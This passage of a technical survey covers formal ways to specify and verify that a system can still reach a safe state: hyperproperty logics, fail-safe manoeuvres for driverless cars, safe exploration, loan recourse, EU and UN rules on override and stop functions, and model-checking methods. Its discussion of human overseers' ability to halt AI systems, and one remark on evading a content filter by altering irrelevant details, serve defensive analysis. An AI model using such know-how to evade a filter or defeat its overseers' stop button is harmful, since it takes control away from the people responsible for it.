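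In the door example, ⟨⟨policy⟩⟩ F safe is false because the environment can respond to either of the policy's possible first moves in a way that makes the run unsafe.

We can make the policy safe in two ways. We can change the order so that the policy sees which door is open before it chooses, or we can let it stay away from both doors and count that as safe whichever door opens. The table compares three requirements on the resulting systems. The exists-forall requirement is ∃π′ ∀π. same_choice(π, π′) → safe(π), which means that some choice is safe on every run that includes it.

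| System | Forall-exists: a safe run with the same open door | Exists-forall: one choice that is always safe | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy chooses, then a door opens | passes | fails | fails |
| A door opens, then the policy chooses | passes | fails | passes |
| The policy chooses first but may stay away | passes | passes | passes |

The forall-exists requirement passes in every row, so passing it does not show whether the policy can protect itself. The exists-forall requirement is the knowledge formula for a policy that observes only its own choice. It gives the right answer when the policy must decide before anything else happens, but is too strict when the policy can observe first. Only the strategy formula accounts for this order.

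Beutner and Finkbeiner consider a more general game in which a player builds the witness run step by step while an opponent builds the run that the witness must match. They prove that if the player has a winning strategy, then every run has a witness. The converse fails because the player may need to know the opponent's future moves. In a proof, researchers can use "prophecy variables" to give the player hints about those moves, but a policy in operation has no such hints.

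ATL formulas describe one run at a time, as CTL formulas do. Beutner and Finkbeiner's logic HyperATL* names the runs that result from strategies, so that a formula can compare them. For the leaking scheduler, Beutner and Finkbeiner require that for every run π, the scheduler has a strategy that reproduces π's public outputs whatever secret inputs arrive. The scheduler may know all of π, but not the future inputs on its own run. The leaking system fails this stricter requirement. Their later paper, *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023), gives another example of what ATL* (the fuller version of ATL) cannot express, namely that one group of agents can reach a goal sooner than another.

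### Who makes the choice?

In HyperATL*, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means the same as ∃ when the group A contains every player, because together the players can produce any possible run. When A is empty, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means the same as ∀, because no player is trying to make the formula true and it must hold on every run. An existential quantifier over runs therefore treats the policy, the user and the environment as if they were cooperating.

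This matters for "some run reaches safety", because the user may be the one who makes the run safe. A policy that refuses only benign requests passes requirement 2 because some users make benign requests. Adding "on the same input" holds the first request fixed, but the team still controls everything after it.

Suppose an assistant refuses harmful requests only if the user later mentions a weapon. For every harmful request there is a run on which the assistant refuses. AG (harmful → EF refuse) can also hold, as long as the user could still mention a weapon whenever a harmful request is pending. But ⟨⟨assistant⟩⟩ F refuse is false, because the user decides whether a refusal happens and can prevent it by never mentioning a weapon.

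A program may also leave unclear who resolves its open choices. Clarkson and colleagues say the earlier program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit may be acceptable if both output values are equally likely. But if an adversary can influence the choice, the program can leak the secret.

The chooser may also be a designer who settles the open choices before the system runs. "The assistant can refuse" then means that some refinement of the specification always refuses. Policy P passes this test, but a designer can turn it into Q as easily as into S, so this reading guarantees nothing about what the designer will build. Finkbeiner describes a version of this task called controller synthesis. The designer starts from a model in which they control some steps, and looks for a set of those steps to delete so that the remaining system satisfies a given formula. For HyperLTL formulas, an algorithm can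 always decide whether such a set exists. If the designer must instead find an implementation from scratch, no algorithm can decide every case.

### Able to refuse

For an assistant that receives one request and gives one answer, requirement 3 is the right formula for "able to refuse". The policy sees the request before it answers, and nobody else acts in between, so the hindsight problem cannot arise. A refusing run therefore exists for every harmful request exactly when the policy has a strategy for refusing every harmful request.

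This equivalence depends on how we model the policy as a player. If the player can make any move that the software accepts, even Q has a strategy for refusing, just as an assistant that never refuses may still have refusal among its available actions. To describe the policy itself, we must limit the player to the actions that the policy permits in each state. Q then cannot refuse, so it fails.

In a longer conversation or an agent's task, the harm may become clear only after several steps, and the agent may have committed itself by then. "For every run, some run on the same request refuses" is too weak here, because the witness may have turned away long before the current point. A better requirement is that in every state where a harmful request is pending, the policy can refuse as its next move:

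AG (harmful → ⟨⟨policy⟩⟩ X refuse)

Here AG has its usual meaning, and the states must include any internal commitments. The requirement rules out the assistant that waits for the user to mention a weapon. It also rules out the early chooser, which cannot refuse once it has committed. If a supervisor makes the decision, the supervisor replaces the policy as the player.

### Able to reach a safe state

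A driverless car needs more than one move to reach a safe state, and other road users act in the meantime. Suppose the car wants to stop on the hard shoulder, but another car is beside it in the lane it must cross. AG EF stopped can hold at this point because the other driver might make room. If that driver can keep matching the car's speed, the car has no strategy for reaching the shoulder. "Able to reach a safe state" therefore calls for a strategy, and the car must have one at every point of its journey:

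AG ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ (¬collision U stopped)

The "until" is necessary because F stopped would also be true of a car that stopped by hitting something. A forall-exists requirement would be weaker still. A run on which the car left the motorway before the other driver appeared could satisfy it, even though a car that stayed on no longer has that option.

Requiring a strategy that works whatever others do can also be too strict. If the model allows another driver to ram the car at any moment, the car never has such a strategy and every design fails. Engineers therefore have to limit what other road users can do in the model, for example by assuming a maximum acceleration. The guarantee then holds only while real drivers stay within those limits.

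The formula sets no deadline either, so a car that needs an hour to find a place to stop satisfies it. An engineer can add a fixed limit by counting steps. But according to Finkbeiner, HyperLTL cannot express the weaker requirement that there is one point in time by which an event has happened on every run. For a car with a failing brake, the engineer would have to put a number in the formula.

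## Where do AI systems already have to keep a safe option available?

Driverless cars are the best-developed case. In several research designs, the car follows a planned path only if its software has also found a manoeuvre that would take it from that path to safety. Similarly, a robot exploring unknown ground must have a way back, a lender's model should let rejected applicants qualify through some change in their data, and certain AI systems must give the person in charge a way to stop them.

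### A fail-safe manoeuvre for every planned path

Software that plans a car's path usually assumes that other road users will do whatever is most likely. If they do something else, the path may end in a collision. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore add a check that runs while the car is driving:

1. The planner proposes a path.
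2. For every other road user, the software computes all the places that road user could occupy over the next few seconds while obeying traffic law.
3. The software finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still avoid all those places.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving onto the hard shoulder. The manoeuvre must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.
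5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed path up to that point. If it fails, the car continues with the path and manoeuvre from the previous check.

The software repeats the check as the car moves, and it normally finds a new manoeuvre before the car needs the old one. The proof that the car always has a safe plan is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. After each check, the car has either a new verified plan or the previous one, which remains valid because it allowed for every legal move other road users could make.

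Computing all the states in which a car can stay safe indefinitely would take too long, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set. The car must be far enough from the vehicle ahead to brake in time, or far enough to swerve into the next lane. If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car, the required braking distance is

v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ

where v is the car's speed, a is its maximum deceleration, w and b are the same quantities for the vehicle ahead, and δ is the delay before the car's brakes act. With a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 15.5 metres to stop behind a stationary obstacle. Staying within this set is an invariant of the kind that can replace a possibility requirement when the model is accurate.

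With m for a manoeuvre and b for a legal behaviour of the other road users, the rule is:

∀ check ∃m ∀b. safe(m, b)

The existential quantifier ranges over the car's own manoeuvres and comes before the quantifier over what others do. A plain forall-exists requirement would let the car choose its manoeuvre with hindsight, as in the door example. Requiring a safe strategy would be enough, and is less demanding than requiring a fixed manoeuvre. For example, "brake if the van pulls out, otherwise drive on" may be safe even though neither braking nor driving on is safe in both cases.

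One advantage of a fixed manoeuvre is that the car can store it. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes a design that keeps the last verified manoeuvre in redundant memory, so the car can carry it out even if the hardware that computes new ones fails. The planner can also be replaced or retrained without a new safety proof, because the check treats the planner's output as untrusted.

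### How well the check works

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. For one experiment, they wrote a malicious planner that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In other experiments, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that had cut in and braked, and swerved around a foam pedestrian.

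A check that considers every legal behaviour could also make a car too cautious. To measure this, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driving four times through afternoon traffic near Munich, 17 kilometres each time, and ran the check on the recordings. In the drive with the most interventions, the software found a fail-safe manoeuvre in 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.36%). They examined the other 101 cases by hand and judged 47 interventions justified, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The remaining 54 were unnecessary, most often because the software did not account for right-of-way rules, but in 14 cases because the program that searches for manoeuvres failed in a safe situation.

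Those 14 cases show that a failed search does not prove that no manoeuvre exists. The design errs on the side of caution by assuming that none exists whenever the search finds none. The unnecessary interventions would have been modest, with the longest lasting 1.75 seconds and slowing the car by 30%.

The guarantee is also limited, because Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and that other road users obey the law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, a 2020 paper from the same group, uses the term "legal safety" for a car that never causes an accident as long as others follow the rules, though someone else can still hit it. The software can drop the assumption of lawful behaviour for a road user it detects breaking a rule, but by then it may be too late to avoid them. The Technical University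 of Munich (TUM, 2020) reported that the check did not worsen the car's driving in simulations.

Stopping gently is more comfortable, but it leaves the car fewer paths to choose from. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that the prediction of where other road users could go has to cover the whole time the car needs to reach a safe state. A gentle stop takes longer, so other road users could reach more places, and the software rejects more paths.

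Recent designs apply the same idea to more complicated planners. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes driving software built from separate behaviours, each of which must supply a fail-safe path along with its planned one. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions, and a separate program computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. The safe option therefore does not depend on the language model, which may be stochastic and poorly understood.

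### What traffic rules require

Traffic rules put the requirement differently. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of driverless vehicles, defines a "minimal risk manoeuvre" as one that stops the vehicle in a safe condition. The resulting state is a "minimal risk condition", in which the vehicle is stable and stopped and the risk of a crash is lower. An amendment on automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), requires the vehicle to go directly to this condition when the system recognises damage or misuse. Leaving out the deadline implied by "directly", the rule for damage is:

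∀π. G (damage(π) → F stopped(π))

This rule is a trace property. A damaged car that could stop but keeps driving violates it. A manufacturer can comply only if the car has a safe manoeuvre available whenever damage might occur, although the rule doesn't mention one. Pek and Althoff's check is one way to ensure that such a manoeuvre is available.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June 2026 that a United Nations forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, and that they should enter into force in about a month. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle security company, describes two instruments, a technical regulation that countries write into their own law and Regulation 185, which lets countries recognise each other's approvals. But Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of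 January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object.

The UN rules are less demanding than the research about where the car ends up. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of draft guidance, the rules set out when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not how it gets there or what the final state is. Possible examples in the guidance include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder and driving to the nearest parking space. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on reporting duties, notes that manufacturers need not report a stop in an unsafe place and that the regulation does not define such a stop. A car that stops in a motorway lane may therefore have reached the required condition, though it may not be able to remain safe there indefinitely.

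### Being able to finish

Engineers of automated factories met a related problem in the 1980s. In the supervisory control theory of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, a supervisor is a program that watches a system and may disable some events, such as starting a machine. It cannot disable others, such as a breakdown. The designer marks the states in which the system has completed its task. The system is nonblocking if every sequence of events that can occur has a continuation that ends in a marked state:

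∀s ∈ L ∃t. st ∈ Lₘ

Here L contains all finite sequences of events that can occur, Lₘ contains those that end in a marked state, and st is s followed by t. This is the AG EF pattern, with "task completed" in place of "safe".

Designers need this condition because a supervisor enforces prohibitions by removing runs. Suppose two machines share two tools and each needs both. If each machine takes one tool and the supervisor forbids returning a tool before a job is finished, neither machine can continue, so the system is blocked even though no forbidden event has occurred.

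Like other AG EF requirements, nonblocking doesn't ensure that the system ever completes its task. The continuation that would complete it may depend on an event the supervisor can't cause, such as a repair.

### Being able to return

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and observing the results. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most methods for exploring an unknown environment assume it is ergodic, meaning that for all states s and s′ there is a policy that leads from s to s′. This assumption fails for a helicopter that learns to fly by trial and error, because no policy leads from a crash back to flight.

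Moldovan and Abbeel ask for less. The agent has a home state and an exploration policy, and somebody may recall it at a random time T. The exploration policy is δ-safe if

∃r. Pr(the agent gets home from its state at time T by following r) ≥ δ

where r is a return policy and δ is a probability chosen by the user. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about what its environment is like. The agent doesn't have to go home unless recalled.

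One example is a landscape of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. At one point it could move east, but it would have to return over a square it has not seen. One of the five possible heights would block its return, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. An agent that must be certain it can return (δ = 1) stays where it is.

The existential quantifier ranges over return policies, and its position matters. Moldovan and Abbeel describe two equally likely environments in which an agent can go from S to B. The way back is through U in one environment and through L in the other. Each environment has a return policy, but an agent at B doesn't know which policy to use. They therefore require a single return policy that works with sufficient probability across all the environments the agent considers possible. The forall-exists version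 fails for the same reason as in the two-door example, except that here the agent lacks knowledge about the present instead of the future.

They also reject two simplifications. The first is to replace the uncertain environment with its average. Suppose a door is either permanently locked or permanently open, with equal probability. In the average environment, each push succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing will eventually get through. With the actual door, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting through, however often it pushes.

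The other simplification is to list the safe states and forbid the rest, as an invariant does. Such a list cannot express a requirement with a probability below one, because that requirement applies to the policy as a whole. In one counterexample, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, but one can return with probability 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. A risky step may be acceptable once but not if the agent repeats it forever.

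Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It first finds the best policy for returning, with a penalty for steps whose outcome is uncertain. It then finds the best exploration policy for which the resulting lower bound on the chance of return is at least δ.

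Moldovan and Abbeel tested this in a simulation of a rover on a real stretch of Martian terrain, two kilometres by one. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps.

| Explorer | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 |
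| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 |

Requiring the rover to keep a way home more than doubled what it learned, even at the cautious setting of 0.98, because the rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. Return could not be guaranteed on this terrain. Planning each step took about 6 seconds at 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds without the requirement. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later achieved similar guarantees with less computation, in environments where each action has a fixed result. Its agent starts from a few states known to be safe and cautiously extends the set.

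### A way for rejected applicants to qualify

A bank may use a model to decide who gets a loan. An applicant has recourse if some change that the applicant could make would reverse a rejection. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a way to check whether it exists for each rejected person. The model f takes a list of facts x about a person and returns 1 for approval or 0 for rejection. A(x) is the set of changes open to that person. The requirement is:

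∀x. f(x) = 0 → ∃a ∈ A(x). f(x + a) = 1

The existential quantifier ranges over inputs to the model, which is deterministic and gives one answer per input. In the earlier assistant example, "some run" and "every run" were equivalent for such a system because the witness had to have the same request. Here the witness has a different input, so the two are not equivalent.

Kothari and colleagues give a small example with 150 people and two facts about each: whether they have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both facts can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate model rejects only the people for whom both are true. Of these 42 people, 15 are good risks, and none of the 42 can do anything to change the decision.

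To check real models, Kothari and colleagues list every combination of values that a person's data could change to, called the person's reachable set. Their program finds the smallest permitted change, records it, excludes it and searches again until none is left. The constraints can link several facts. For example, a person who adds two years of account history also becomes two years older. The program then queries the model on every combination in the set. One approval proves that the person has recourse. If the model rejects them all, this proves that the person has no recourse when the list is complete, but the result is inconclusive when it isn't.

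The reachable sets depend only on the people and the constraints, so they can be reused for any number of models. Kothari and colleagues trained three kinds of model on three credit datasets. The table shows the share of rejected people who had no recourse.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc (home equity loans) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
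| german (German credit) | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| givemecredit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The random forest was the worst choice on two datasets and by far the best on the third, so a lender has to check each model on its own data. On heloc, XGBoost was about as accurate as the random forest and would have left fewer people without recourse.

Tools that only search for a helpful change are a poor substitute. With an XGBoost model on the heloc dataset, the widely used tool DiCE suggested an impossible change to 42.1% of the rejected people. It found nothing for another 42.7%, about half of whom did have recourse. As with the car's search for a manoeuvre, failing to find an option was weak evidence that none existed.

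Forall-exists fits this requirement well because the applicant knows the decision before acting and nobody is trying to thwart them, so they need no strategy against an opponent. But the formula is weaker than an applicant would want. Any permitted change satisfies it, however slow or expensive, and it assumes the bank will still be using the same model when the applicant returns. It also leaves out how the applicant would learn which change to make.

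Kothari and colleagues included only constraints that apply to everyone, such as the fact that people don't get younger. Actual applicants face further obstacles, so a finding of "recourse" may be wrong for a particular person, although a finding of "no recourse" is reliable. The researchers therefore recommend using the check to flag harmful models but not to certify safe ones.

The same formula can also describe a defect. If a model screens posts for banned content, a user who can turn a rejection into an approval by changing irrelevant details can evade the filter. Whether such a change should exist depends on what the model is for.

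### A person who can stop the system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them during use. Among other things, the overseers must be able to override the system's output and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current deadline depends on the final form of that amendment.

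The Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle law, which contains a similar option. Under the 2022 regulation, if the safety concept provides for an operator in the vehicle or at a remote site, that operator may ask the driving system to start a minimal risk manoeuvre but may not drive. The 2026 amendment requires tests that demonstrate "the possibility of system override or deactivation" from inside and outside a self-parking car.

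AG EF halted would be too weak for this duty, since a system that ignores the stop button and sometimes halts of its own accord could satisfy it. The overseer needs a strategy, and with d as a deadline the requirement is:

AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩ F≤d safe_halt

An overseer can have such a strategy on paper and still be unable to use it.

One reason is the time it takes for a command to arrive or a person to react. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that instructions reach a rover on Mars after a delay of 16.6 minutes, in which it could travel about 20 metres. An operator on Earth can send a stop command at any moment, but it will arrive too late to save a rover that is ten metres from a crater. On a road, a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in the two seconds a person takes to react. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe manoeuvre deliberately begins at the last possible moment, which leaves no time for a human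 decision. The deadline d must therefore include the time a person needs to notice, decide and act.

The overseer must also recognise when to act. Suppose a harmful run and a harmless one look the same on the overseer's screen until the damage is done. The stop button works in both, but the overseer has to treat them alike, and stopping every run would make the system useless. The agent at B is in a similar position, because it has a way home in either environment but doesn't know which way to take. A realistic formula would limit the overseer to strategies that depend only on what the overseer can see.

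Finally, the person may do nothing. Under rules for driver-assistance systems published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems support drivers but don't replace them, so the driver must supervise the system throughout. A driver who is asleep could still have the option to intervene but wouldn't use it. The AI Act addresses this partly by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and that organisations using a high-risk system assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

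Another approach, used by vehicle engineers, is to make the safe option the default. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a definition from the British standards body BSI, lists a driver's failure to respond to a takeover request among the reasons a vehicle may have to stop. According to AUTOCRYPT's account of the new UN rules, a car that relies on a person as its fallback must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself if that person doesn't respond. This replaces the requirement that a human action exists with a requirement that the car stop on every run where nobody responds in time.

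A default of this kind needs a state in which doing nothing is safe. A car can usually reach one by parking. Halting a model that screens loan applications prevents further wrong rejections but leaves applicants waiting, so somebody has to decide in advance what the safe state is.

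## How is the existence of a safe run proved when the system is known?

The driving software described above has to find a fail-safe manoeuvre again at every check. Engineers who have a complete description of a system, as a list of its states and steps or as source code, can instead prove before it runs that every run has a witness. Such a proof also covers runs that nobody has observed. But the usual method for comparing runs cannot produce this proof, and the methods that can produce it have so far worked only on small systems.

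### Why running copies side by side fails

The usual method is self-composition. For example, one 2-safety requirement is that an assistant always gives the same answer to the same request. To check it, we build a larger system from two copies of the assistant running in parallel, so that each of its states is a pair of states. The requirement then becomes an ordinary safety property of the larger system, which must never reach a pair where the copies received the same request and gave different answers. A standard model checker can search for such a pair. For policy P, it finds one where one copy refuses H1 and the other helps. A k-safety requirement needs k copies, and the number of states grows with each copy. Two copies of a system with 1,000 states have up to a million pairs.

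The composed system contains every pair of runs, but requirement 3 (for every run on a harmful request, some run on the same request refuses) only needs each first run to be paired with at least one second run that refuses. Requiring the second copy to refuse in every pair would wrongly reject P, which meets requirement 3 but has a pair in which both copies help with H1. Requiring a refusal in just one pair overall would wrongly accept T, which refuses H1 but never H2.

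One way to prove that a safe run exists is to decide in advance how to pick that run, the witness, and write the choice into the formula, which then needs only "for all" quantifiers. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues warn in *Verifying Hyperliveness* that this takes deep knowledge of the system and is prone to errors. No algorithm can confirm in every case that the new formula implies the original one.

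### Keeping every candidate

Automata-based model checking gives an exact answer for any system with finitely many states. An automaton here is a finite machine that reads a run step by step and accepts or rejects it. To check ∀π ∃π′. φ, a model checker can proceed as follows:

1. It builds an automaton that reads two runs together and accepts the pairs that satisfy φ.
2. It combines this automaton with the system and lets it guess the second run. The result reads only π, and accepts it exactly when some guess is a witness.
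3. It builds the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that the previous one rejects. These are the runs without a witness.
4. It looks for a run of the system that the complement accepts. If there is none, every run has a witness.

The complement takes the most computation because it must rule out every guess to establish that a run has no witness, so it has to track every state a witness could be in. In the two-door example, where the policy must stand in front of a door before the environment opens one, a witness could be standing on the left or on the right, and the complement has to track both possibilities until a door opens. An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, so 20 states give more than a million sets, and the constructions for infinite runs are even larger.

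The table shows how much memory the problem requires, according to Coenen and colleagues.

| Requirement | Growth with the system | Growth with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Only "for all" quantifiers | logarithmic (NLOGSPACE-complete) | polynomial (PSPACE-complete) |
| One change of quantifier, such as forall-exists | polynomial (PSPACE-complete) | exponential (EXPSPACE-complete) |

Algorithms can solve NLOGSPACE problems in polynomial time, whereas every known algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. The first row is the same as for ordinary LTL, so comparing runs takes little extra computation when the property doesn't require a witness. Each further change of quantifier adds another exponential to the complexity.

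Coenen and colleagues consider complementation completely impractical for realistic systems, but some tools still use it to get a definite answer. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, list AutoHyper as one such complete checker. It enumerates the system's states one by one.

### Committing to one candidate

The game from the discussion of strategies, in which a player builds π′ step by step while an opponent builds π, does not need the complement. The player commits to one witness instead of tracking every possible one. A position in the game consists of a state for each run and a state of the automaton that tracks the formula, and an algorithm can determine the winner in time polynomial in the number of positions. A winning strategy for the player constructs a witness π′ for every run π, much as Lamport's strategy did in the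 proof that y = 17 is always reachable.

An engineer who already has a strategy can give it to the model checker. The strategy then determines every choice in the second copy, so no existential quantifier remains and self-composition works again. Checking takes memory logarithmic in the combined size of the system and the strategy, and polynomial in the size of the formula.

Coenen and colleagues added this option to MCHyper, a model checker for hardware circuits. They measure circuit size in latches. Each latch stores one bit, so a circuit with n latches has up to 2ⁿ states. One test used clean and manipulated models of a car's emission control program. It checked that the output changes sharply only after a sharp change in the input, while allowing for the program's nondeterminism. These checks took between 1.8 and 160 seconds on models with 17 to 25 latches. Another test checked the symmetry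 of the Bakery protocol, in which processes take turns like customers who draw numbers. Symmetry here means that for every run there is one in which processes have swapped roles. Checking a version with five processes and 90 latches took just under eight minutes.

People wrote the strategies for these tests. Coenen and colleagues also built a tool that searches for strategies, but this is much harder, and the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. They tried it on the dining cryptographers, a protocol that lets a group find out whether one of its members paid for dinner without revealing who. Given a finished protocol, the tool found a strategy in 1.2 seconds. When it also had to design the protocol, it ran out of time. It did design a three-state resource-sharing system that satisfied both symmetry and a further hyperproperty, but took 14 minutes.

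### Telling the player about the future

The player can lose this game even though every run has a witness. In the two-door example, the player has to choose a side on π′ before either door opens on π, so the opponent can open the door on the other side.

A prophecy variable gives the player the missing fact. It is an extra input p that announces something about the rest of π, in this case that the left door will open. It has no effect on the system's behaviour, and it may be wrong, but the player only has to succeed when it is right:

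∀π ∃π′. (p(π) ↔ F left_opens(π)) → (same_door(π, π′) ∧ safe(π′))

The player now wins by going left if p is true and right if it is false. Coenen and colleagues prove that this requirement holds exactly when the original one does. Since p is a free input, each run π also has a version with the correct announcement, and the witness for that version satisfies the original formula.

The announcement must concern only π. If p predicted which door opens on π′, the player could falsify the prediction by opening the other door. The formula would then be true even if the player had not produced a safe run.

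Coenen and colleagues wrote their prophecies in LTL, but some witnesses depend on whether π will stop showing a certain label at an even or an odd step, which LTL cannot express because it cannot count. This limitation never affected their experiments. Beutner and Finkbeiner, in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification*, removed it by allowing any prophecy that an automaton can recognise. They prove that if a finite system satisfies a forall-exists formula, finitely many such prophecies are enough for the player to win.

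Their proof also shows how to construct the prophecies. The construction is simplest when the part of the formula after the quantifiers is "temporal safety". There is then one prophecy for each pair of a state s that π′ could move to and a state of the automaton that tracks the formula. The prophecy is true exactly when the rest of π has a witness that continues from s, so the player only has to move to a state for which the prophecy is true. In the two-door example, the prophecy for "standing on the left" is true exactly when the left door will open, so the construction produces p without human help. But the number of prophecies grows with the number of states, and Beutner and Finkbeiner's tool HyPro can handle only small systems.

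A proof that uses prophecies is as good as any other for secrecy. But if a policy has to protect itself, needing a prophecy is a warning sign, because the policy has none when it runs. Winning without prophecies doesn't prove that the policy can protect itself either, because the player also controls the user on π′. The assistant that refuses only after the user mentions a weapon can therefore pass.

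### Games for other quantifier orders

Until recently, the game method applied only to forall-exists formulas. With other quantifier orders it can "prove" false claims. Take the system in which a door opens first and the policy then chooses a side, and the requirement that some choice is safe on every run that includes it:

∃π′ ∀π. same_choice(π, π′) → safe(π)

This is false, because either side is unsafe if the other door opens. But if we play the game as before, the player sees which door the opponent has opened on π and chooses that side on π′. The opponent can make the same choice, which is safe, or a different one, in which case the requirement doesn't apply. The player wins because π′ depends on π, although the formula requires the same π′ to work for every π.

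*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) solves this problem by limiting what the players can see. Each run in the formula has its own player, who sees only that run and the runs before it. In the door example, the player who builds π′ no longer sees π, has to choose a side blindly, and loses. In general, no algorithm can solve games in which several players have different information, but one can solve these because each player sees everything that the earlier players see.

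For exists-forall formulas the new game is complete, so the player wins whenever the formula is true. This also gives an exact method for forall-exists formulas that needs no prophecies. One plays the game for the negation, which is true if some run has no witness, and the original requirement holds if the player loses. However, this method still requires heavy computation, as complementation does, because the standard way to solve a game with a hidden run is to track the set of all states that run could be in.

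The game can also be used for formulas with more changes of quantifier, such as the ∃∀∃∃ claim that, on some run, one agent knows that another doesn't know a certain fact. A win still proves that the formula holds, but the player may again need prophecies to win.

### Plans as proofs

*Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) translates the game into a problem in AI planning, the search for a course of action that reaches a goal. Planning researchers have spent decades building fast search programs, which can then solve the game. Each action moves the witness π′ by one step, and an unpredictable side effect of the action moves π.

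If the formula requires something to happen eventually, as requirement 3 does, the planner must find a strong plan, which reaches the goal whatever the side effects are. If the formula forbids something for ever, the planner looks for a strong cyclic plan, which always keeps the goal reachable. For this case, Beutner and Finkbeiner add as the goal a "win" state that can be reached by chance at any point before the formula is violated, but never afterwards. A plan that always keeps the win state reachable therefore never violates the formula.

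In both cases, a plan proves that the requirement holds, but the absence of a plan does not disprove it, because the planner can use no more information about the future than the player in the game can. Without a prophecy, the planner would find no plan for the two doors.

Planning has the advantage of describing the problem compactly. For two runs of a system with 1,000 states, a game needs up to a million pairs of states, multiplied by the number of automaton states. A planning language can record each run's position separately, which takes about 2,000 facts plus one for each automaton state. Beutner and Finkbeiner compared the two approaches on randomly generated forall-exists formulas. On the largest model, whose games had about 106,000 positions on average, solving the game took 21 seconds and planning took 5.1 seconds. On the smallest, with about 38 positions, both took half a second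 or less. On two other small models, solving the game was faster.

Another kind of planning, conformant planning, gives an exact answer. A conformant plan is a fixed list of actions that reaches the goal whatever happens, without the agent observing anything along the way. *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃∗∀∗ Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) proves that an exists-forall formula is true exactly when the corresponding planning problem has a conformant plan. For a forall-exists requirement, one again checks the negation, so a conformant plan would describe a run that has no witness. In the two-door example, each of the four runs has a witness, so there is no conformant plan and the requirement holds.

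A conformant plan therefore refutes the forall-exists requirement, whereas a plan in the 2024 translation proves it. Here the requirement is proved only by showing that no conformant plan exists. Planners are designed to find plans, and they may have to exhaust the whole search to show that there are none.

Beutner and Finkbeiner do not expect the direct translation to perform well in practice. They tested the reverse translation, from conformant planning problems to HyperLTL formulas, and found that current model checkers could not solve even medium-sized problems. They attribute this to the checkers exploring all possible witnesses, whereas planners use rules of thumb to try the promising ones first. They think model checkers should use such rules too.

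### Programs with unbounded data

The methods described so far need a finite list of states. A program with integer variables can have infinitely many, so a proof has to work with formulas that describe many states at once. *Automated Software Verification of Hyperliveness* (Beutner, 2024) presents ForEx, a tool that does this for programs that terminate. ForEx checks whether, for every result of one program, another program (or a second copy of the same one) can produce a result that stands in a stated relation to it.

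ForEx follows the rules of a program logic, which derive facts about a program from its text:

1. It works through the first program with formulas that cover every result the program could produce.
2. It works through the second program. Wherever that program has a free choice, ForEx inserts an unknown, μ, instead of a value.
3. It records any limits that the second program places on μ.
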